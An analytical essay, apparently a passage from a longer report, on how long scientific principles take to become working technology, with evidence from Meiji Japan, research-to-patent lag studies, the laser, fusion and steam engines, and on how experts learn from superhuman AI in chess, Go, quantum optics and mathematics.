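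Many other poor regions had cheap labour and built railways without the same result as Japan, which weakens the objection that Japan would have moved into textiles anyway once it had banks and railways. A stronger objection is that Japanese industry did not learn from books alone. Mill owners bought British spinning machines, the government hired foreign engineers, and some Japanese engineers trained in Lancashire. The study can show that books helped in addition to these things, but not that books would have been enough without them.

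### Were the books principles or recipes?

If the Japanese books taught general science, the Meiji case is good evidence that people can develop industries from principles. But if the books taught procedures, the case is evidence that procedures are valuable, and an answerer that gave only principles would withhold them.

The translated books seem to have been closer to recipes than to scientific principles. Juhász and colleagues define technical knowledge as written-down engineering, commercial and industrial practices. One of the manuals they use to measure relevance, an American guide to cotton spinning from 1851, covers the size of the building, the gearing that carries power through it, and the operation and maintenance of each machine. The manual is in English, so it doesn't show what Japanese translators chose, and they surely translated some physics and chemistry as well. The study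 doesn't separate the effect of books on theory from that of books on practice. We could learn far more about an answerer from a count of each kind in each industry than from the total.

On present evidence, Meiji Japan gives little support to the view that principles are enough. It does count against the view that written knowledge is nearly worthless without personal contact, since Japanese readers apparently got a great deal from books. The British laser builders, however, got very little from journal articles.

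The age of the technology probably explains much of this difference. People had been running cotton mills for about a century, and manual writers had learned which mistakes beginners make and how to warn against them. Machine makers had also built a lot of skill into the machines, so a mill owner did not need to know how to cut a gear. The TEA laser was new, and its builders were still finding out which details mattered. A principle from an answerer would be even newer, so people would have to use it for some time before anyone could write a good manual, unless the answerer could foresee the practical problems from theory and was allowed to describe them.

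Withholding recipes would therefore set people back more where a good manual would have been enough, as in much of ordinary manufacturing, than where people need long practice even with full instructions.

### Absorptive capacity when machines also learn

Cohen and Levinthal built their theory on how people learn, which is by linking new ideas to ones they already have. In *Minds and machines* (2026), Pedota argues that a theory based only on human learning is no longer enough, because firms now also take in knowledge through AI systems. Current AI systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and a firm can use those patterns even if none of its staff would have noticed them.

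Pedota sorted existing research on AI and knowledge in firms, then interviewed experts from eight firms that put AI at the centre of their business. He uses both to propose several additions to the theory. Firms collect data separately from their search for outside knowledge. Their prior knowledge includes data inherited from past work and an understanding of how to use AI. They also need ways to coordinate what people learn with what machines learn, and to put some tacit knowledge into digital form.

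In the model, γ would depend on a firm's data and its skill with AI as well as on its own research. Suppose two laboratories receive the same principle about superconductors. One has twenty years of digital records of every furnace run, including the failures, and the other has kept only the samples that worked. An AI system could search the first laboratory's records for conditions that are worth revisiting in light of the principle, perhaps a cooling rate that someone tried once in 2015 and abandoned. The second laboratory would have to repeat those experiments, even if its scientists were just as good.

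Pedota expects such advantages to build on themselves, as they do in the original theory. A firm with more data and AI experience gets more from the next system, while a firm with neither may not know how to begin. Pedota also cites warnings that AI systems trained on biased data will systematically mislead the firm, and that what they have learned can become outdated when conditions change. A new principle might well be such a change. If it leads chemists to a family of compounds that nobody has made, twenty years of records on other compounds could mislead them.

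The interviews generate hypotheses but don't test them. Eight firms that chose to build their business around AI can't show how much AI raises absorptive capacity in general, and Pedota does not claim to measure it. His theory also concerns commercial firms that absorb data and existing knowledge, not scientists who receive a correct theory that no one has applied. Still, it gives a reason to think that γ for an answerer's users may depend on more than what they have studied themselves. Laboratories could raise γ in advance by recording their failed experiments in enough detail for a machine to use.

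## How long past principles took to reach practice

Economists and medical researchers have measured how long discoveries take to become useful, and their averages range from under 4 years to 45. The studies cover different fields and periods, and they start and stop measuring at different points. A patent usually comes before a product, and a product goes on sale in one country long before people use it around the world.

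### From a paper to a patent, a product and wide use

Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Ahmadpoor and Jones traced citations among nearly 5 million American patents and 32 million scientific papers. When a patent cited a paper directly, the patent application came about 6 years after the paper on average. Many papers were linked to a patent only indirectly, through a later paper that cited them, and those links typically formed within 20 years. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80 per cent were linked to a patent directly or indirectly. But a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper, and many patents never become products.

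Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed 76 major American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. According to research executives, about 11 per cent of the products and 9 per cent of the processes would have come at least a year later without academic research from the previous 15 years. On average, these reached the market about 7 years after the last academic finding they needed. Larger firms were slower. His regression implies about 6 years for a firm with $1 billion in annual sales and 9.5 years for one with $10 billion, although it explains only 30 per cent of the variation between firms.

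The academic research in Mansfield's survey often provided something close to a principle. In his example, academic studies of organo-silicon chemistry laid the groundwork for industrial silicones but did not provide the specific inventions. In the drug industry, 27 per cent of new products depended on recent academic research, but universities themselves had made perhaps only 10 or 15 per cent of drug discoveries. Mansfield repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. The lag had become significantly shorter, according to a summary of his 1998 update, *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

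Research takes longer to make a whole industry more productive. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, found that academic research affected manufacturing productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

The longest averages come from studies of how inventions spread between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The newest estimate comes from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added recent digital and renewable-energy technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag fell from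 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Even after adopting a technology, developing economies used it about half as intensively as advanced ones.

In medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) traced the history of treatments whose benefits had been claimed in a study cited at least 1,000 times. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes their main result, a median of 24 years between the first description of the treatment and the first highly cited study. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

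| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, in Kellogg Insight | 5 million US patents, 32 million papers | Publication of a paper | Application for a patent that cites it directly | Mean of about 6 years |
| Mansfield, first survey | Innovations by 76 US firms, 1975–85 | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction | Mean of about 7 years |
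| Mansfield, second survey | Innovations by 77 firms, 1986–94 | As in the first survey | As in the first survey | Shorter than in the first survey |
| Adams | US manufacturing, 1949–83 | Appearance of academic research | Effect on an industry's productivity | About 20 years |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, in Science-Based Medicine | Treatments with highly cited studies, 1990–2004 | First description or patent | First highly cited study | Median of 24 years |
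| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Adoption by a country | Mean of 41 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Adoption by a country | Mean of 45 years |

A single invention could produce most of these figures. Suppose a physicist states a principle in 1950, and another academic publishes the last finding that a product needs in 1963. A firm applies for a patent in 1969 and starts selling the product in 1970, and the average country adopts it in 2011. The lag from the last finding is 6 years to the patent application and 7 years to the product. The lag from the principle is 20 years to the product and 61 years to adoption by the average country, which comes 41 years after the product goes on sale.

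### How the samples distort the averages

All these averages leave out discoveries that nobody ever used. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) avoided this problem by starting with the discoveries. It followed 101 papers published in leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly stated that their findings might lead to a new treatment or form of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result. Only five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors widely used only one of those.

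For the median lag of these 101 findings to be 24 years, 51 of them would have to be in use within 24 years, but only five were in use after about 20. The rest were unlikely to come into use later, because findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one afterward. So a study that includes only successes can report a lag of two decades even when the typical discovery is never used.

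An answerer's principles might do better than those papers. Many of the 96 findings that didn't lead to a licensed treatment were probably wrong, or held in mice but not in people, whereas the principles would by assumption be true. But a true principle can still lead to a drug that is toxic, or that no company wants to develop.

Time limits also shorten some of the averages. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before an innovation. If real lags were spread evenly between 0 and 40 years, those under 15 years would average 7.5 years, which is close to his result. He points out that an earlier study with no such limit found an average of 7.2 years. That is some reassurance, but the earlier study covered different industries and many very small firms, some of them probably founded to exploit the research.

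Figures for recent discoveries have a similar problem, because the longest lags haven't ended yet. The European Research Council studied 6,671 projects funded between 2007 and 2016 and found an average of 3.7 years between a paper and a patent application that cites it (Science|Business, *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited*, 2023). At the time of the study, patent applications had cited only 40 per cent of the projects, and any that cite the others later will raise the average. This may also explain part of the fall to 15 years that Fink and colleagues found, since nobody can yet have adopted a technology from 2005 after a delay of 40 years.

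Other choices make lags look longer. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured each lag from when someone first described or patented a substance, not from when anyone had reason to think it would treat the disease. Vitamin E had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed that it greatly improved survival. The median lag was 44 years for treatments whose claimed benefits were contradicted or found to be smaller by later research, and 17 years for the rest. The overall median of 24 years therefore includes long waits for benefits that turned out to be exaggerated or absent. Measuring from the first member of each wider class of treatments raised that median to 27 years.

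A historian can lengthen almost any lag by finding an earlier paper that contained part of the idea. For example, people usually date the laser's principle to 1917, when physicists were still missing an important part of it.

### The laser: 43 years

In 1917 Einstein showed that light can stimulate an excited atom to emit more light of the same frequency. A beam passing through a gas therefore gains light from the excited atoms, but it loses light to the unexcited ones. The beam grows only if more atoms are in the higher energy state than in the lower one, which physicists call a population inversion. At ordinary temperatures the lower state always holds more atoms. The ratio between the two states is approximately

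N2/N1 = exp(−hν/kT)

Here N2 and N1 are the numbers of atoms in the higher and lower states, ν is the frequency of the light, T is the temperature, and h and k are the Planck and Boltzmann constants. For the microwaves that ammonia molecules emit, N2/N1 at room temperature is about 0.996, so the two states are almost equally populated. For the red light of a ruby laser, it is about 1 in 10^30. This is one reason the maser, which amplifies microwaves, came before the laser.

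The physicist Charles Townes thought of the maser in April 1951, at a Navy conference on ways to generate millimetre waves, according to a chronology by the American Institute of Physics. He and his students had one working by 1954. He began a systematic study of an optical version in the summer of 1957, and Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in May 1960. The laser came 43 years after Einstein's paper, and 34 of those years had passed before Townes had his idea.

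Missing instruments explain much of that wait. Invention & Technology's *Laser* (2010) recounts that Townes had worked on microwaves and radar during the war. In a history by Nokia, he says he chose ammonia partly because his laboratory already had the cavities, waveguides and techniques for its wavelength. Few laboratories had such equipment before 1945. Townes knew of no rivals, but Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were developing the same idea in Moscow. The two groups arrived at it independently within a few years, after three decades in which nobody built the device, which suggests that something they both needed had only recently become available.

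Physicists had also not realized that they could create a population inversion and put the excited material in a cavity, where the waves could pass through it repeatedly. Einstein's paper implied this but did not state it. Valentin Fabrikant suggested in the Soviet Union around 1940 that a material with a population inversion would amplify light, but few people noticed. Gas-discharge tubes were common by then, so someone might have built a gas laser before the maser. It would have been difficult, because the first gas laser, in December 1960, needed mirrors with very good reflective coatings.

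If nobody could have built a maser before 1945, missing instruments account for 28 of the 34 years and missed implications for at most six. If a gas laser was possible by 1940, missed implications account for at least 11 years. An answerer would have cut the delay from missed implications to an afternoon. In 1920, a physicist could have asked it what followed from Einstein's paper and learned about population inversion and cavities without being told which material to use.

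Going from maser to laser still took design work. According to Optica, a laser needs a medium with suitable energy levels, a way to invert their populations, and a cavity for light waves. Arthur Schawlow and Townes published a detailed proposal in 1958, and Maiman built a laser less than two years later. If their paper counts as the first statement of the principle, the laser is one of the fast cases.

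Demand had little effect on when people invented the laser, but more on when they used it. The Navy held the conference because it wanted millimetre waves, but Schawlow said of the research, "we had no application in mind". The American Physical Society notes that the early laser had few practical uses, although the first laser sights and surgical tools soon followed. Supermarkets did not start scanning barcodes with lasers until 1974, and compact-disc players went on sale in 1982, 65 years after Einstein's paper.

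### Fusion power: more than 90 years

Fusion has taken even longer, and much less of the delay comes from people missing what the principle implied. Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fused nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 1934. By 1939 Hans Bethe had explained how fusion powers the stars. Engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s, but as of October 2026 no such station was supplying electricity to customers.

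The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what a reactor would have to achieve. For a fuel of deuterium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, physicists now usually write the condition for a reaction that heats itself as roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10^21

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre, T is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts, and τ is the number of seconds the plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) would hold its heat. At a temperature of 15, or about 170 million °C, and a density of 10^20, the plasma has to hold its heat for 2 seconds. The principle is clear and gives engineers an exact target, but not a way to reach it.

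Plasmas in the early fusion machines lost heat much faster than designers had hoped. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported far better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber with strong magnetic fields. Western physicists doubted them until a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969 and measured the plasma's temperature, so progress in fusion depended partly on the invention of the laser. In 1982 German physicists unexpectedly discovered a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled how long it held heat. An answerer could have helped a great deal with such questions, perhaps saving ten or twenty years.

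Materials have been harder to provide. In a tokamak, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field if the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is designed for a field of 5.3 tesla at the centre of its plasma. SPARC, a much smaller machine that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, is designed for 12.2 tesla, which would give about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. Its magnets use tape made from copper-oxide superconductors, which were discovered in 1986, and manufacturers needed decades to produce the tape in quantity. Engineers in 1960 could not have built such magnets, even with a perfect theory of plasmas.

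Other parts of a power station remain unproven. The reactor walls have to withstand years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and no existing machine can test them fully. A plant that produced 1 gigawatt of fusion heat for a year would use about 56 kilograms of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own from lithium. Money has also been short. In 1976, American planners estimated the cost of several routes to a demonstration reactor, but Congress did not sustain the spending that the faster ones required.

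Lasers have so far given better results than magnets. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. By April 2025 it had reached 8.6 megajoules from 2.08. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the fusion energy was about 3 per cent of what the facility used. For magnetic fusion, ITER's 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and the first deuterium–tritium operation in 2039. In 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems was aiming to start its SPARC reactor in 2027. If the first commercial plants open in the 2030s, fusion will have taken about 100 years to get from principle to practice.

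### Recipes that came before their principles

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes between propositional knowledge, which is about how the world works, and prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes, which is about how to make or do things. An answerer's principles would be propositional, as are plain facts and regularities that nobody has explained, such as which ores melt easily. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes Mokyr's view that the Industrial Revolution lasted because people connected the two. Scientists' explanations improved techniques, and problems with techniques gave scientists new questions.

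Mokyr calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base. A technique can work with a very narrow base, sometimes no more than the knowledge that it works. But such a technique is hard to improve or adapt to new conditions, and people waste effort on changes that a theory would have ruled out.

Steam engines worked for more than a century before anyone understood them properly. According to the magazine TR News, Denis Papin built a small working model in about 1690 and Thomas Savery made a full-scale engine about eight years later. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824, and physicists stated the main laws of thermodynamics only around 1850.

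The engine did have some science behind it. Natural philosophers had been studying air pressure since the 1640s, and Papin condensed steam under a piston so that air pressure would push the piston down. Savery used high-pressure steam instead, but the metalworking of his time was not good enough for it. Newcomen's engine came about 70 years after the work on air pressure began, so it can be an example of practice before theory or of a long delay between theory and practice, depending on which theory we count.

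The early builders of steam engines lacked Carnot's theory. In its modern form, the largest fraction of heat an engine can turn into work is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the temperatures of its hot and cold parts in kelvin. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is about 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed 1 per cent or less. An engineer who knew the formula would have known that much more efficient engines were possible in principle, and that hotter steam would raise the limit. In the 1890s, some 70 years after Carnot published his ideas, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine based on them. His original design proved impractical, and he needed several years of experiments to produce an engine that worked.

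Medicine has many techniques that people use with little understanding of why they work, including general anaesthesia and metformin. Chemists made metformin in 1922, but the French physician Jean Sterne did not report using it for diabetes until 1957. Working without a known principle can be dangerous as well as slow. Hanaoka Seishu, the Japanese surgeon who developed an early general anaesthetic, is said to have blinded his wife while perfecting the dose.

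Unlike these recipes, a principle is of little use until someone puts it into practice. On its own, it mainly shows people what not to try, as thermodynamics does with perpetual-motion machines. Answers that contained only principles would therefore be less immediately useful than recipes, but people who used them should find it easier than Newcomen did to improve what they built.

### What an answerer would shorten

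One way to estimate how much time an answerer could save is to look at how long inventions took to appear once everything they needed was available. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, asked the AI model Claude to estimate this for 166 major inventions, and (Roughly) Daily reprints much of his analysis. For more than half of them, the earliest date someone could straightforwardly have made the invention was on average no more than 10 years before the actual date. Of the 60 inventions after 1900, three quarters were within 10 years. Missing technology was the main obstacle far more often than missing science. The turbojet, for example, needed better compressors and heat-resistant steels, not a new physical theory.

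If these estimates are right, pointing out missed implications would have brought most modern inventions forward by at most 10 years. Potter treats the dates as an AI's best guesses. His list also contains only things that people had invented by about 1970. It leaves out any useful machine that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet, and an answerer might be most valuable for finding such machines.

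An answerer could also help with the missing technology, because better steels depend on principles too. Engineers who wanted a turbojet in 1920 could have asked why metals weaken at high temperatures. But they would then have had to develop the steel before building the engine, so a principle far ahead of current practice might be put to use only after several successive lags.

An answerer could shorten some of the measured lags more than others. Mansfield's 7 years start when the last academic finding is available, so they consist mainly of the firm's own work, and an answerer that gave only principles would leave most of that time in place. It could save more time before that point, since the firms in his survey thought their innovations would have taken at least 9 years longer on average without the academic research. Adams's 20 years probably include more time that an answerer could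 save, because he found that searching for useful knowledge and developing it took far longer than studies of industrial research had suggested. The 41 to 45 years that countries take to adopt an invention start when the recipe already exists, so an answerer could do little to shorten them.

In medicine, a recipe could easily shorten the time between describing a substance and finding a use for it. Metformin was described in 1922 but not used for diabetes until 1957. At any point in between, an answerer could have told doctors to try it. A principle-only answerer could have explained that the liver releases too much sugar in type 2 diabetes, but not named metformin, so researchers would have had to look for a compound that reduces that release. They would have had to test many compounds, though they might have chosen metformin early because it resembled substances already known to lower blood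 sugar.

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced penicillin, which killed bacteria, and Howard Florey's laboratory treated its first patients with it in 1941. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* describes a gap of this length as normal. Much of the difficulty was in purifying an unstable substance and producing enough of it. An answerer could have explained why penicillin broke down, but chemists would still have had to work out each step of the purification.

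In the 2003 study of 101 medical findings, those with at least one author working in industry reached human studies about eight times as fast as the rest, with a plausible range of 3 to 19 times. Companies may have joined the most promising projects, but they also had the money and staff to continue after the paper came out, which many university laboratories lack. If the same is true of an answerer's principles, they would reach patients sooner when the people asking already had a factory, a budget and a reason to use the answer.

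## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

People discovered the principles behind the laser and fusion power themselves. Nobody has yet had to apply a principle from a superhuman answerer, but for about ten years experts have been trying to learn from machines that outperform them, at first in games and more recently in physics and mathematics. Most of these machines produced moves, designs or proofs without a clear explanation of why they worked. To learn from them, people had to work back from a correct result to the idea behind it, which tests comprehension.

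### Chess: four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human chess lacks, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

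AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a pattern in those numbers that consistently separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines in its search. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples, which excluded 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. The study could therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the typical superhuman concept may be much harder to teach.

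The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
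|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because whole-number changes that follow this pattern can't have a standard error below about 0.3. Even with a standard error of about 0.3, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

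In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king position, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

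Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, which would have helped to test both possibilities.

The grandmasters received worked solutions and no stated principle, the opposite of what a principle-only answerer would provide. Schut and colleagues did describe the concept in words, as using tactical motifs that exploit the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic goals, but admitted that this might not capture its depth. A strong player could do little with that description alone. Some knowledge may be easier to teach by example than by description, so an answerer that could not give worked examples would lose a useful way of teaching. It could perhaps use examples from old,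 harmless problems, if the new principle also applied to them.

### Go: seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and its successors soon became much stronger than any human player. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

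In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published the largest study of what players learned from such programs. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

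The timing of players' improvement suggests that watching a superior player was not enough to produce it. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite play, describes a study in which the quality of decisions stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program became available. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where professionals doing military service had no access to such a program and did not improve significantly, while those with access did.

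*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) makes a similar comparison using 1.3 million moves by professional Go players. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. Later programs let players see the programs' ratings of alternative moves and their predictions of how the game would continue. Players' decisions moved closer to the machine's level only after they could see this analysis.

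This is encouraging if people can question the answerer. But the Go programs did not explain any principles. A player could ask about every candidate move in any position and get a number within seconds. The equivalent for a chemist would be asking how well each compound would work, and an answerer that gives only principles would have to refuse such questions.

Players may also have copied some moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a superhuman program's choices much more often since 2017, when such a program became public. A move that a player memorised from a program could count as novel in Shin's data if no person had played it before.

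In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of positions that professionals get into. They used a program to estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other, and called the result tension. A player can deal with each fight separately when tension is low, but one move can change the outcome of several fights at once when it is high.

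Professional Go players sustained more tension after 2016 than before, and came close to one superhuman program's level. But the increase began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than the best players, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it. In evenly balanced positions, people also made more and more errors as fights accumulated through the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues think that players have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than the programs do. Researchers with an answerer could have a similar problem if they learned which experiments looked promising but lacked the skill to carry them out.

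### Quantum optics: designs that people can reuse

The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues write programs that design experiments with photons, particles of light. The aim is often to arrange sources, mirrors and detectors so that several photons end up in a particular entangled state, in which measurements on them are linked. The early programs found arrangements that no physicist had thought of, but these were long lists of components assembled partly at random, and many of the components did nothing useful. Physicists needed weeks or even months to understand why a design worked.

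*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced Theseus, an algorithm built to make its solutions easier to understand. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Krenn and Champion recall that the group had to define understanding before they could design for it. Like Kaiser and colleagues, the group defined it as the ability to see a theory's consequences without exact calculation, a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt.

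Theseus represents an experiment as a graph. Each point is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a source that may send a pair of photons down two paths. The colours of a line show the states of its photons. The algorithm begins with all possible lines and adjusts their strengths until the graph produces the desired state. It then deletes a line and adjusts the strengths again, repeating these steps until it has a small graph that still works. For one state of six photons, each with three possible values, it began with 135 lines.

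Physicists had already proved that no experiment of this type could produce that state perfectly, because an unwanted outcome always appears. Theseus found a way to make the unwanted outcome as rare as they liked. In its solution, each of the three wanted outcomes has an amplitude of ω and the unwanted one has an amplitude of ω³. Probability is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the unwanted outcome is ω⁴ times as likely as each wanted one. That ratio is about 1 in 120 when ω is 0.3 and 1 in 10,000 when ω is 0.1. Lowering ω from 0.3 to 0.1 also makes usable results about nine times rarer.

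Once the physicists saw this in the graph, they could extend the method to more photons and more values per photon without running the algorithm again. They had taken a general idea from one solution and used it to write new designs, which is closer to what an answerer's users would have to do than anything in the chess or Go studies.

Theseus was fast enough to solve a problem again after each deletion, which made the pruning practical. An earlier program had found 51 of 81 target states in 150 hours of computing. Theseus found 51 in under 15 minutes and 76 within two hours.

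Krenn's group still uses the general ideas from Theseus for most of its design work in quantum optics, and laboratories have carried out many computer-designed experiments, according to Krenn and Champion. But Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and Krenn (2022) reported in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* that the wider field had not yet adopted the approach, and they released software to make it easier to use. Turning a graph into a working experiment took relatively little work, because physicists could translate the graph into equipment they already had.

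### Checking a proof and digesting it

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous problems in mathematics. They often released their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that such software can check a proof without being able to find one. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, writes that Lean also lets people divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence.

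Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes but accidentally defines a prime as any odd number. Lean will accept a valid proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions to notice the mistake.

Readers may also learn nothing from a checked proof. The mathematician Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for reorganising, simplifying and connecting a proof already known to be correct until people can learn from it. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites his own digestion, published in July 2026, of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. His article *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) covers the wider subject and is based on a lecture he gave that month at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

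*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises the stages in Tao's account as proof generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalisation. Canonicalisation means that a result becomes part of what mathematicians teach the next generation. Tao thinks that AI is already strong at generating proofs and is quickly getting better at verifying them, while the other stages still need sustained human work. According to the magazine Plus, he called canonicalisation the most valuable stage and the one that AI tools are least able to optimise.

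When people solve a problem themselves, they usually do some of this work along the way. Tao notes in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* that they record where they got stuck, cite earlier papers and learn from failed attempts. He worries that AI will separate these things from the solution, so that a proof could be verified in Lean without showing where its methods came from.

### The unit distance problem

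Mathematicians absorbed one of the first major results quickly. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with unit spacing, a point away from the edges has four neighbours at that distance. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point far enough from the edges also has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about four times as many unit distances from the same number of points.

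Erdős used larger numbers of this kind to make the number of unit distances grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, and most experts probably agreed. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some constant ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

Nine mathematicians posted a shorter and more general version of the proof on the same day. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), they explain that Erdős's grid corresponds to one simple number system. The model used an endless sequence of larger number systems, in which some numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in far more ways. Earlier mathematicians had developed the most important techniques, some of them decades before. The new step was to let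 the number systems grow without limit and apply the result to this problem.

Mathematicians also improved the proof as they worked to understand it. The model's argument used many prime numbers with a special property, and Will Sawin realised after reading it that one prime would be enough. Alon and colleagues replaced one type of number system with another that was easier to write about. They considered part of the original argument "unnecessarily subtle".

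The nine posted this on the day of the announcement, so they must have seen the proof beforehand, and we can't tell from the date how long they took to understand it. But they clearly understood it well enough to simplify it. They already knew nearly all the ideas in it, and this helped, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would predict.

The result also shows that a true and important statement can be far from practical use. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, so the improvement over n reaches a factor of two only when the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

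### Ten results and a dispute

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. Four weeks later, mathematicians still disagreed about one of them, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) compare this with what happened in May and argue that machine checking moves the work of verification without reducing it.

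By their measurements of file size, OpenAI left people only a tiny fraction of its release to read. The proofs, which Lean can check without help, come to 20.6 megabytes. The statements that a person has to read come to 55.6 kilobytes, so the proofs are 379 times as large. The statement of the disputed result is only 223 lines long.

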